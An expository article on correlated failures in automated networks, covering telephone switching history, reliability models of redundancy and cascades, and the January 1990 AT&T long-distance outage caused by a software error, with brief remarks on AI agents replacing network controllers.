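# Correlated failure after removing human operators from networked systems

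## How telephone networks came to run without operators

A correlated failure is one in which several parts of a system fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. For example, if telephone exchanges in ten cities stop connecting calls within the same 15 minutes, it is probably not a coincidence. Telephone, power, air traffic and cloud computing networks usually guard against breakdown with spares, which are of little use if they fail along with the parts they back up. Automation can add to this problem by placing identical machines with identical instructions at many sites, and by removing the people who would have noticed a fault and worked around it. Telephone networks provide an unusually long record of both changes, from the first switchboards of the 1870s to the software fault that severely disrupted AT&T's long-distance service in January 1990.

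In a common-cause failure, one shared defect, input or dependency disables several parts, as when a programming error stops every exchange that runs the program. In a cascade, the failure of one part triggers the failure of the next. For example, an overloaded exchange can tie up equipment in its neighbours until they cannot connect calls either. A manual fallback lets people keep a service running, or restore it, without its usual automation, as when an operator connects emergency calls by hand while the automatic exchange is out of order.

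### Work at the switchboard

Every early telephone had a line to an exchange. In the first exchanges, such as the one in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878, a switchboard operator joined the caller's line to the other person's by plugging wires into a board. Today this is the job of a switch, a machine that connects a call or passes traffic on towards its destination.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how operators divided the work in the large exchanges of AT&T, the company that dominated American telephone service from the 1880s to the 1980s. An "A" operator watched for the light that signalled a waiting caller and asked for the number. Usually she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. Some calls also needed a "tandem" operator to reach the right exchange. At busy times an "A" operator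 might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators built long-distance connections, looked up numbers, or dealt with wrong numbers, cut-off calls and faulty lines.

Besides connecting calls, the "A" operator timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know how to reach somebody. Callers also reached her first in an emergency, so exchanges that later installed dial equipment had to make new arrangements for emergency calls. Long-distance operators set up calls by speaking to operators at the far end, so they could try another path when the first was busy or noisy.

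Operators also helped find faults. An operator who encountered a bad trunk (a circuit between two exchanges) could identify and report it, according to *Engineering and Operations in the Bell System* (1983), a textbook that Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, wrote for its new engineers. Once customers dialled their own calls, nobody could tell which trunk a call had used after the caller hung up, so the company had to rely mainly on routine automatic tests.

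Manual service also had weaknesses. Some small communities made too few calls to justify an operator at night or at weekends, and a strike or an epidemic could leave many switchrooms unstaffed at once.

### From dial pulses to stored programs

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic switching system in 1889, and the first installation followed in 1892. In his "step-by-step" design, the caller's dial controlled the switches directly. In a 1,000-line exchange, the first digit lifted a moving contact to one of ten levels, where it swept sideways to find a free switch for the right hundred lines. The second digit lifted that switch to a row of ten lines, and the third moved it along the row to the correct line. Small independent companies adopted the system first. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

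For large cities, AT&T developed machines that stored the dialed digits before acting on them. The panel system entered service in 1921 and the No. 1 Crossbar in 1938. In a crossbar exchange, a "marker", a block of relay logic that all callers shared, searched for a free path, set up the connection in less than a second and moved on to the next call. Engineers call this arrangement common control.

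Long-distance calls took longer to automate. A crossbar switch for long-distance traffic opened in Philadelphia in 1943, and an improved 1953 model could send a call over another group of trunks when the first was busy. In 1947, most of North America adopted a single numbering plan that gave each telephone a unique ten-digit address. The No. 5 Crossbar of 1948 recorded call details for billing. Together, these changes let customers dial distant numbers themselves, and the operator no longer had to choose the route or write the billing ticket.

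After a trial in Morris, Illinois, in 1960, AT&T opened its first computer-controlled local exchange, the 1ESS, in Succasunna, New Jersey, in May 1965. Engineers had formerly wired the switching logic into relays. In the 1ESS it was a stored program, so they could add a new service by changing the software. The 4ESS, a long-distance switch introduced in 1976, could handle more than 550,000 calls in its busiest hour, and 91 were in service by the end of 1982.

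Until 1976, switches generally sent dialled digits and other control signals over the circuit that would carry the conversation. That year, AT&T began to move these signals to a signalling network, a separate data network over which switches exchange the messages that set up calls and show which switches are working. Relay stations called signal transfer points pass each message to the right switch. The first version used a standard called Signalling System No. 6. Its successor, Signalling System 7 (SS7), suited faster digital links, and in 1983 Bell Labs expected to introduce it soon.

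AT&T replaced its last manual exchange at midnight on June 4, 1978, when dial service reached Santa Catalina Island, California, home to about 2,000 people.

### Why the replacement took nearly ninety years

AT&T began automating late and finished very late, although it had money, its own factories and a long familiarity with automatic switching. Feigenbaum and Gross give an organisational reason for the late start, which is that telephone sets, directories, billing, prices and buildings had all developed around operators. For instance, callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not enter on a dial that had only ten digits. AT&T eventually put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name.

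In their model, a firm carries out several activities that all depend on one central task, here the switching of calls. Let α be the saving from automating both an activity's own task and the central one, and β the benefit of having the two match, whether both are manual or both automatic. Each activity then costs 1 − β if everything is manual, 1 − α/2 if only the switching is automatic, and 1 − α − β if everything is automatic. Automating the switching alone therefore raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2. For example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the three costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. The model shows why a company might wait until it could change everything together, but it does not establish how large α and β were at AT&T.

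The slow finish has more to do with scale. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections among them, which passes one billion at about 45,000 subscribers. If automation lowers the cost of serving each possible connection from c to c′, it saves roughly (c − c′)Q²/2, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. Consistent with this, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 7% of places outside the largest 500. Across AT&T's whole system, the dial share rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940.

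Feigenbaum and Gross argue that monopoly doesn't explain the slow transition. They note that American regulation rewarded capital spending, and that Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991) took about as long to get from their first automatic exchange to the end of their last manual one. The comparison makes a peculiarity of American regulation less likely as the cause, but it doesn't show what would have happened under competition, because state postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries.

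Because the change was slow, old and new machines worked side by side for decades, and a defect in one design could not reach all the others. On January 1, 1983, step-by-step equipment served only 13% of AT&T's local lines but still made up more than 45% of its local switching systems, according to Bell Labs. Another 180 exchanges were No. 1 Crossbars, and the last panel exchange had closed only the previous September. Nobody had planned this variety as a safeguard, and AT&T was replacing the older equipment as fast as the economics allowed.

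### Switchboard operators and network controllers

When towns and smaller cities first converted to dial, the number of telephone operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment fell by about 30%, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. Feigenbaum and Gross measured these changes by comparing places before and after conversion, using places that had not yet converted as a control. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that women who were operators at the time of conversion were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

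In 1982 operators still helped with collect and person-to-person calls, looked up numbers and explained why a number no longer worked. Machines did nearly all the switching, and the old long-distance switchboards made up a small and shrinking share of operator positions. Telephone companies would have had too few switchboards and operators to return to manual service on any large scale.

Network controllers, unlike operators, watch, reroute and repair a network that otherwise runs automatically. The term here includes technicians on site. By the early 1980s AT&T had eight regional network management centres and a national one in Bedminster, New Jersey, where staff monitored trunks and switches on large displays. Automatic controls were enough on most days. People prepared for predictable peaks, such as Mother's Day, and dealt with unforeseen events. When Mount St Helens erupted in May 1980,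 attempts to call the region ran at three to five times the level of Mother's Day the week before. Controllers can block some of these calls close to where they begin. Bell Labs judged that without such measures, emergency calls from the affected area could not have got through.

Repair also moved to central sites. From 1974 a computer-based system let technicians monitor and operate about fifteen exchanges from one control centre, ideally no more than half an hour's travel from any of them. Repair was centralised partly because skill was scarce. Electronic exchanges broke down less often than electromechanical ones, but their faults were harder to diagnose and could affect many more customers. Because breakdowns were rare, technicians got little practice on the difficult ones. The centre's computer was already taking over some of the controllers' routine work. It could take a faulty trunk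 out of service, test it, and then either restore it or print a repair ticket.

When AT&T removed its switchboard operators, it kept network controllers to look after the machines. AI agents, meaning systems built on an AI model that take actions in other systems, could now replace those controllers by taking over much more of their work, including diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The telephone analogy is limited because the history of telephone networks includes no period when a national network ran without controllers. That history can still show what controllers contributed when automated networks failed.

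### When failures became shared

The design of the early automatic exchanges suggests that automation alone did not bring correlated failure. In a step-by-step exchange, each call held its own chain of switches, and each switch had its own control relays, so a worn switch affected only the calls that reached it. A fire or power loss could shut down the whole exchange, but it could do the same to a manual one. Common control meant that a fault could affect more callers, because a dozen or so markers might serve everyone in a large crossbar exchange, although the exchange in the next district had its own markers. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on how the machines worked rather than on a count of their outages.

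Congestion could spread from switch to switch before telephone exchanges were computerised, because crossbar exchanges already had everything the process requires. When a switch with common control tries to pass a call to a congested neighbour, it must hold a piece of sending equipment until the neighbour has a receiver free. After 20 to 30 seconds it gives up, having tied up that equipment for several times the normal period. Other calls then queue behind it, and the congestion can spread to more switches. Bell Labs simulated a network with a design capacity of 1,600 erlangs (one erlang is one circuit in continuous use) and offered it 3,200. The network carried about 1,800 at first, but after about 40 minutes these failed attempts rose steeply and the traffic it carried fell. The timing is only illustrative, because the engineers relied on simulation. Real episodes of congestion seldom repeat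 closely enough to analyse.

A common-cause failure across a whole country also requires distant exchanges to have an element in common. Crossbar exchanges shared a design, and a flaw in it could recur in each of them. But changing a wired exchange often meant rewiring it on site, so new mistakes spread slowly. Stored programs changed this because all computer-controlled exchanges of one type used the same instructions, which AT&T called the generic program. Only data such as the size of the office or its lines and routes differed from place to place. New versions did not reach every exchange at once, which limited the spread of a new error for a while but did not protect against an old error that every version contained.

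The signalling network introduced another shared dependency. A single signalling link might serve 4,500 trunks, and Bell Labs recognised that its failure could disable all of them at once. AT&T therefore duplicated the signal transfer points and sent the links over separate geographical routes. It also duplicated the central processors of its computer-controlled exchanges. These precautions work well against a cut cable or a burnt-out component. They do much less against a program error, because both processors run the same program, or against a harmful message, because either route can deliver it.

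## Theory: why identical controllers fail together

AT&T's duplicate processors gave good protection as long as they failed for unrelated reasons. Suppose two channels, which could be processors, programs or people, can each do the same job, and each fails with probability p. If they fail independently, both fail with probability p². If p is 0.01, the pair fails together once in 10,000 occasions, and three such channels fail together once in a million.

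### One number for shared causes

The beta-factor model, which safety engineers use for redundant equipment, assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables every channel at once. The remaining failures occur independently. For two channels:

P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When p is 0.01, the probability of losing every channel is as follows.

| β | Two channels | Three channels |
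|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the pair fails together twice as often as it would if failures were independent. If one in ten does (β = 0.1), the pair fails together about 11 times as often, and adding a third channel hardly helps because the shared cause would disable it too.

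When every channel runs the same program, β is 1 for program errors if the copies receive the same inputs in the same state, but often they do not. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites field records of fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept the system going in 82% of the failures that software caused, because many errors appear only in an unusual internal state that the two copies did not share. The value of β therefore depends on how closely the copies' inputs and internal states match, as well as on how similar the copies are.

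### Why separately written programs still fail together

One apparent remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs for the same job. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs will tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. They imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write to one specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion of them that fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives:

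P(both) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

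Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 for independent coins.

The gap is much larger when a few rare inputs account for most of the failures. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. All four programs handle the most common input, which occurs 99% of the time. The two hardest inputs together occur 0.85% of the time. One causes 60% of the programs that teams would write to fail, and the other 70%. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a pair fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 expected if failures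 were independent. This corresponds to a β of about 0.64 in the beta-factor model, even though no team copied another's work. Network fault handling probably has a similar pattern, since most alarms are routine and a few confuse almost everyone.

Adding more programs and taking a majority vote helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, an average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Bringing the system's failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail, adding programs makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. In another of their cases, seven programs did better than any larger number.

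Experiments support the direction of this result. In a well-known one, described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

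### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for teams that must work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or different kinds of testing. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θA and θB, then:

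P(both) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods do badly on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does badly. If the two conditions in the coin example had the opposite effect on the second coin, the probability of two tails would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is lower than if the coins were independent.

In practice, nobody can count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one from a more artificial experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Both calculations needed more programs from each method than a real project would ever have. A more modest benefit is likely, because the inputs that are hard for one method will seldom be exactly those that are hard for the other. Any such difference makes joint failure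 less likely if each channel is as reliable as before.

That condition matters because a second method that produces much worse programs can make the pair less reliable than two programs from the better method. Diversity also has other drawbacks. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict the communication between software and systems engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

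### Cascades, restarts and retries

A cascade can start from one failure with no shared cause at all. Its reproduction number, R, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure leads to R more, then R², and so on. If R is below one, the average total is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives an average of two failures when R is 0.5, ten when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) applies the formula to networks, assuming the network is large enough never to run out of parts. When R is above one, the sum has no limit. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) explains that the cascade may then continue indefinitely. In a real network, it stops when it runs out of vulnerable parts or somebody intervenes.

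Identical machines can raise R. Suppose each switch has four neighbours, and a failing switch sends messages that have a 0.4 probability of disabling any neighbour that has a certain defect. If all four have the defect, R is 1.6. If two of them run a different program that lacks the defect, R falls to 0.8 and the average cascade stops after five failures. AT&T's mixture of old and new exchanges would have lowered R in the same way.

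Automatic restarts can also raise R. A machine that fails and stays down disturbs its neighbours once, whereas one that restarts and fails again disturbs them each time. Restarts also remove capacity. For example, ten machines that share work evenly might each run at 85% of capacity. If one restarts, the other nine must run at about 94%. If a second restarts before the first returns, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%. If overload makes a machine restart, all eight may follow. R isn't constant, because the first failure is fairly harmless and the second can bring down every machine.

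Retries create a similar problem by adding work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second. A brief disturbance slows it down until the computers that use it stop waiting and send their requests again. The service now receives 280 original requests and 280 retries each second. This total of 560 keeps it overloaded after the disturbance ends, even though it could handle the original 280. Limiting retries to 5% of requests would hold the total to 294.

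Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning one that outlasts its trigger because a feedback loop sustains it. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) divides such failures into four classes, according to whether the trigger and the feedback loop each add work or remove capacity. The repeated call attempts in Bell Labs' congestion simulation would count as a loop that removes capacity, since each attempt tied up equipment. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which found that retries sustained more than half of them. Designers still have good reason to include retries, because they work very well against brief faults, as *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) points out.

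A network can break down even when its average R is below one. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) shows that calculations based on R alone can understate the probability of breakdown in a network of limited size. In the model from *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), failures that would die out on average can cluster in one area. If the cluster becomes dense enough, damage spreads from it and the whole network collapses.

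### What simultaneous faults cost

The number of faults in a year is a poor guide to the harm they do, because repair crews can work on only a few sites at once. Suppose a network has ten crews and each repair takes two hours. If 100 faults occur at separate times, a crew can start on each immediately, and the total downtime is 100 × 2 = 200 site-hours. If all 100 occur at once, the crews restore ten sites after two hours, ten more after four, and so on until they restore the last ten after 20. The total downtime is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 20) = 1,100 site-hours.

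More generally, N simultaneous faults, repaired by c crews at r hours per repair, cause a loss of about rN(N/c + 1)/2 site-hours. The loss grows roughly with the square of the number of faults, so 200 at once would cause a loss of 4,200 site-hours. It also depends heavily on the number of crews. With two crews instead of ten, 100 well-separated faults still lose 200 site-hours, but 100 simultaneous faults lose 5,100, and the last repairs finish after 100 hours. A company that judged its staffing by ordinary faults would see no harm in dismissing eight of its ten crews.

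Failure records might not show this risk for a long time. If 100 sites each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week, with a β of 0.1 and ten crews, independent faults cause an average of 1.8 site-hours of downtime a week. The shared fault has a probability of only 0.001 each week, but it stops all 100 sites at once and causes 1,100 site-hours of downtime, which adds an average of 1.1 a week. It therefore accounts for a tenth of the site failures but 38% of the lost time, and it happens about once every 19 years.

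The comparison makes shared faults look somewhat worse than they are, because one diagnosis may serve every site. If controllers can find the error and send a correction to all 100 sites within two hours, the loss is only 200 site-hours. This works only if their diagnosis is correct and the failure has not cut them off from the equipment.

### Coupling and complex interactions

Whether a network can wait for repair depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling, an idea he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which work cannot pause, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Spare resources are scarce, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. A loosely coupled system tolerates delays and changes of order, and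 people can often improvise with whatever is available. Manual long-distance service, with its choice of paths, was fairly loosely coupled.

Perrow's other dimension is how the parts interact. In a linear system, the parts are separate, each control has one purpose, and operators can see directly what is happening. In a complex system, parts share connections and affect each other through feedback, and operators must infer the system's condition from indirect signs. Small failures can then combine in ways nobody expected. If the system is also tightly coupled, the combined failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

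This account suggests caution about adding safeguards. Perrow argues that extra warnings and precautions add complexity and may help create new kinds of accident. Retries are a good example, because they fix small faults but can sustain a large one. Automatic repair might be another. An AI agent that diagnoses and corrects a fault within seconds shortens most outages, but it also leaves no time for a person to stop a mistaken correction.

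*Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that the difficulties are real, but criticises the theory as unnecessarily pessimistic about what engineers can do. Perrow's own example of air traffic control partly supports this criticism, since he thought better organisation and technical improvements had made it less complex and less tightly coupled. The theory also has no unit for measuring coupling, so it cannot predict how often a given network will fail. It is more useful as a list of features to look for, which is roughly how the computer scientist Richard Kuhn later applied it to American telephone outages.

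### The people who remain

Loose coupling gives people time to act, but they also need to know what to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why automation makes this harder. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, then leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator of an automated plant must watch the machinery and take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest.

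Bainbridge gives several reasons why this person will be badly prepared. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may control the process like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall, and much of it develops only through acting and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's present condition, which someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to learn. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing.

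Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. People also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and uses more factors than they can. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

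The first generation of operators after automation can give a misleading impression, because those who used to run the system manually have skills that their successors will never acquire. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the system by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

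Bell Labs had noticed the same problem among telephone technicians. In the repair example, if lack of practice doubled the time for each repair from two hours to four, 100 simultaneous faults would cause 2,200 site-hours of downtime instead of 1,100. Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's studies and does not estimate how quickly skill declines, though researchers have since measured this in experiments. Her remedies assume that an operator stays in the job. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay that applies her argument to people who supervise AI agents, makes the same assumption. A company that removes all its network controllers may have nobody to train.

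### The missing value of β

None of these models supplies the values of R, the repair time and, above all, β that a company would have to measure for its own network before replacing its controllers with AI agents. Agents that run the same AI model share the same training, and often the same instructions, tools and supplier. If the supplier's service fails, β is close to 1. For a mistaken diagnosis, β could be much lower, because the agents see different equipment and their answers vary somewhat between attempts, so they may avoid some shared errors, as the Tandem computers did. A single β is therefore unlikely to describe every kind of failure.

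The same uncertainty applies when one agent checks another's repairs. If each is wrong 1% of the time, a harmful repair gets past the checker about once in 10,000 repairs if their errors are independent, and about 11 times as often if β is 0.1. Choosing a checker from another supplier might reduce β, but only to the extent that the two agents tend to get different faults wrong. Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes are relevant, but they do not directly measure β for agents working in a particular network.

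Measuring β would take a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure before its owner can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Ruling out a β as high as 0.1 in the example of the two agents would take a similar number of repairs without a joint error. Those repairs would also have to represent the faults that occur in service, including the rare and confusing ones that matter most. The conservative practice is to treat a program as new after every correction, so each update to the AI model would restart the count.

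## Case reports: the telephone failures of 1990 and 1991

AT&T had tested its switching software extensively, and the version that failed on January 15, 1990, had already run for a month, including the busy Christmas season. That afternoon, a rare combination of events that the tests had not covered made the software fail, and about half the calls on the country's largest long-distance network failed over the next nine hours. In June and July 1991, an error in another company's software disabled local service in several cities. In September 1991, a power fault that AT&T's staff had overlooked for more than six hours stopped the company's long-distance service in New York.

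### How one switch disabled its neighbours

In 1990 AT&T carried about 70% of American long-distance calls and had 114 4ESS switches. In mid-December 1989 it loaded new software into the processors that linked these switches to the signalling network. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces a trade magazine's interview with Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, in which he explained the change. Under the old software, a switch that had recovered from a fault sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, a recovered switch started sending calls without that message, and each neighbour treated the first call as a sign that it was back.

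This let the network react faster. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, said the error appeared to be in a new feature designed as a backup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990). AT&T had therefore introduced the error while trying to make the network more reliable.

At about 2:25 p.m. on January 15, a piece of equipment that connected the New York switch to its trunks developed a fault it could not correct. The switch followed its normal recovery routine. It stopped taking new calls, notified its neighbours that it had done so, and reset the equipment, which took four to six seconds. Then it returned to service and began sending calls. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper with a detailed account of the code, instead attributes the reset to a routine self-test that found the switch close to its load limit. Seese's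 version is probably more reliable, since he worked for AT&T, but the two accounts agree on what followed.

Each neighbour had marked New York as out of service. When the first call arrived, the neighbour's signalling processor began updating this record. If a second call arrived within a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, the processor overwrote some of its own data. Error-checking software detected the damage and reset the processor.

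Every switch had a duplicate signalling processor, which took over immediately. According to BTW Media's summary of AT&T's technical statement, the duplicate gave so little protection because it ran the same program and had to make the same update while calls were still arriving, so another closely spaced pair of calls could also disable it. The Tandem computers had better protection because their copies ran slightly out of step.

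A switch that lost both processors could not use the signalling network. It sent out a message that it was taking no more calls, recovered a few seconds later, and began sending calls again. These calls exposed all its neighbours to the same error, including those that had recovered from an earlier reset. According to Sterling's *Crashing The System*, a chapter of a book about computer crime, switches in Atlanta, St Louis and Detroit failed first, and the chain reaction crippled the network in about ten minutes.

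Heavy traffic made the error more likely. If calls from a recovering switch reach a neighbour at random, at an average of five a second, the probability that the second call arrives within a hundredth of a second of the first is about 5%. At 20 calls a second, it is about 18%. As switches dropped out, their traffic moved to the ones still working, so closely spaced calls became more common. The reproduction number, R, must have been above one in those first minutes.

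### Two messages and a misplaced "break"

AT&T did not publish the faulty code. The usual explanation is that a programmer misused the "break" statement in the programming language C. Leonard (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, answers an online message that contained this explanation. The explanation dated from January 19, four days after the failure, and other people had already forwarded it several times. It is second-hand, though it fits the timing that AT&T described.

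The following is a simplified version of Burke's pseudocode:

```
 1  while messages are waiting:
 2      take the next message
 3      choose by type of message:
 4          if it is a call set-up message:
 5              if the sender is marked "out of service":
 6                  if the write buffer is empty:
 7                      mark the sender "in service"
 8                  else:
 9                      break
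10              read the message; set pointers to its optional data
11              break
12      work on the optional data
```

A buffer stores data temporarily, and a pointer holds the memory address of some data. In C, "break" leaves the innermost loop or multi-way choice, not an "if". Here, it leaves the choice that begins on line 3. The programmer apparently expected the "break" on line 9 to leave only the "if" statements, so that the program would continue at line 10.

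New York is still marked "out of service" when its first message arrives, so the program goes from line 5 to line 6. The write buffer is empty, and line 7 starts to change the record. Line 10 reads the message and sets the pointers. Line 11 correctly exits the choice, and line 12 works on the right data.

The second message arrives less than ten milliseconds later. New York is still marked "out of service" because the change is not complete, and the write buffer is no longer empty because the processor is still busy with the first message. The program therefore reaches the "break" on line 9 and jumps to line 12, skipping line 10, which would have set the pointers for this message. Line 12 then writes over data that the processor needs for other purposes, and the processor resets.

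If the second message had arrived a little later, New York would already have been marked "in service", and the program would have gone directly from line 5 to line 10 without failing. The error could remain hidden for a month because it occurred only when a switch recovered from a fault while its neighbours were receiving calls in quick succession.

People disagreed about whether AT&T should have found the error. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a testing tool, argues that testers could not have run the faulty branch, because they would have noticed the abnormal behaviour. Running every branch at least once would very likely have revealed the error. Stanley Chow, who worked on a competing switch at Bell-Northern Research, wrote in the RISKS Digest (1990) that a fault in one piece of equipment had spread to a whole site, that the site's recovery had then disabled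 healthy sites, and that a realistic test of recovery should have caught both problems. But he thought such flaws were likely in any system, because recovery code rarely runs and few people think to test it.

### How engineers stabilised the network

Network controllers at AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster saw the trouble at once, as red warning signals spread across a wall of 72 screens. They tried the standard remedies, which did not work. A technician quoted in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) called the scene "chaotic and almost out of control". By late afternoon, engineers had traced the problem to the new signalling software, and Bell Labs began work on a way to override it.

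Engineers finally succeeded by reducing the number of signalling messages. They suspended traffic on the backup signalling links, which cut the messages about recovered switches by roughly half, according to Sterling. This made closely spaced pairs of messages less common, and the effect may have been especially large because a switch lost contact with the network only when such pairs hit both of its processors. If those two events were independent, halving the chance of each would cut the chance of losing the switch to about a quarter of what it had been.

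AT&T applied the overrides at about 10 p.m. and cleared the last problem by 11:30 p.m. Burke partly credits the fall in traffic late in the evening, and the two effects cannot be separated. The network might have recovered overnight without intervention, but it would then have been vulnerable again on Tuesday, a full business day. On Tuesday engineers began replacing the new software with the previous version. They later reproduced the failure in a laboratory and corrected the error.

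The automatic recovery routine kept the failure going, because each reset led to more resets elsewhere. Engineers had to recognise this and disable a backup that normally protected the network, a step that was not among their standard remedies. This took them more than seven hours, even though they had access to their own network and could call on Bell Labs. An automatic system limited to the standard remedies would have had no more success with them than the controllers did.

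AT&T's operators could not have connected millions of calls by hand, but they could have told callers how to avoid the failure. Callers could dial 10222 for MCI or 10333 for Sprint, AT&T's main competitors, before the number they wanted. Both companies used the new signalling technology but reported no failures on their networks. The operators at first refused to give out these codes because company policy forbade them to provide information about a competitor. AT&T changed its instructions later in the day, and Allen admitted that the refusals had made the problem worse.

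Some customers had prepared for an outage. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier, and it reported minimal interruption. But AT&T could not move businesses' toll-free numbers to a competitor during the failure, because its engineers were giving priority to the network as a whole.

### Why the older signalling system kept working

AT&T was still moving from Signalling System No. 6 to SS7. According to Sterling, 80 of its 114 switches used SS7 by the end of 1989, and the company had left the other 34 on the older system in case the new one had early problems. Calls that relied on the older system still went through, which prevented a complete collapse and showed engineers that the fault was in SS7. On the day of the failure, Sims reported that the older system was handling most of the network's calls.

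Sterling and Seese both say the December update reached all 114 switches, yet the older system survived. It probably survived because only SS7 messages caused the faulty lines of code to run, so a switch still using the older system could hold the faulty program without running them. If so, the difference in how the older system worked protected it, and its age or quality mattered little.

AT&T had introduced SS7 cautiously but seems to have treated the December update as a routine improvement. In a staged rollout, a change is installed on a few machines first and on the rest only after those have run safely. This might not have revealed the error, since the update ran for a month before it caused serious trouble. The rollout would have had to continue until a switch recovered from a fault in heavy traffic. Keeping some switches on the old version would have limited the damage even if nobody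 had found the error.

### How many calls failed

Burke puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million, while Sterling gives about 70 million. The most useful figures come from a question-and-answer sheet that AT&T prepared for its employees, which an online digest published along with readers' letters such as Tamkin (1990). On January 15 the network completed 83 million of 148 million attempted calls, or 56%, and the other 65 million did not go through.

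Even without a network failure, many call attempts are unsuccessful because the line is busy or the caller gives up. On a typical business day, AT&T handled 110 million attempts and completed 80 to 85 million, so 25 to 30 million were unsuccessful. Subtracting these from the 65 million unsuccessful attempts on January 15 leaves about 35 to 40 million additional ones. This estimate is rough because January 15 was a public holiday, and calling patterns would have been different.

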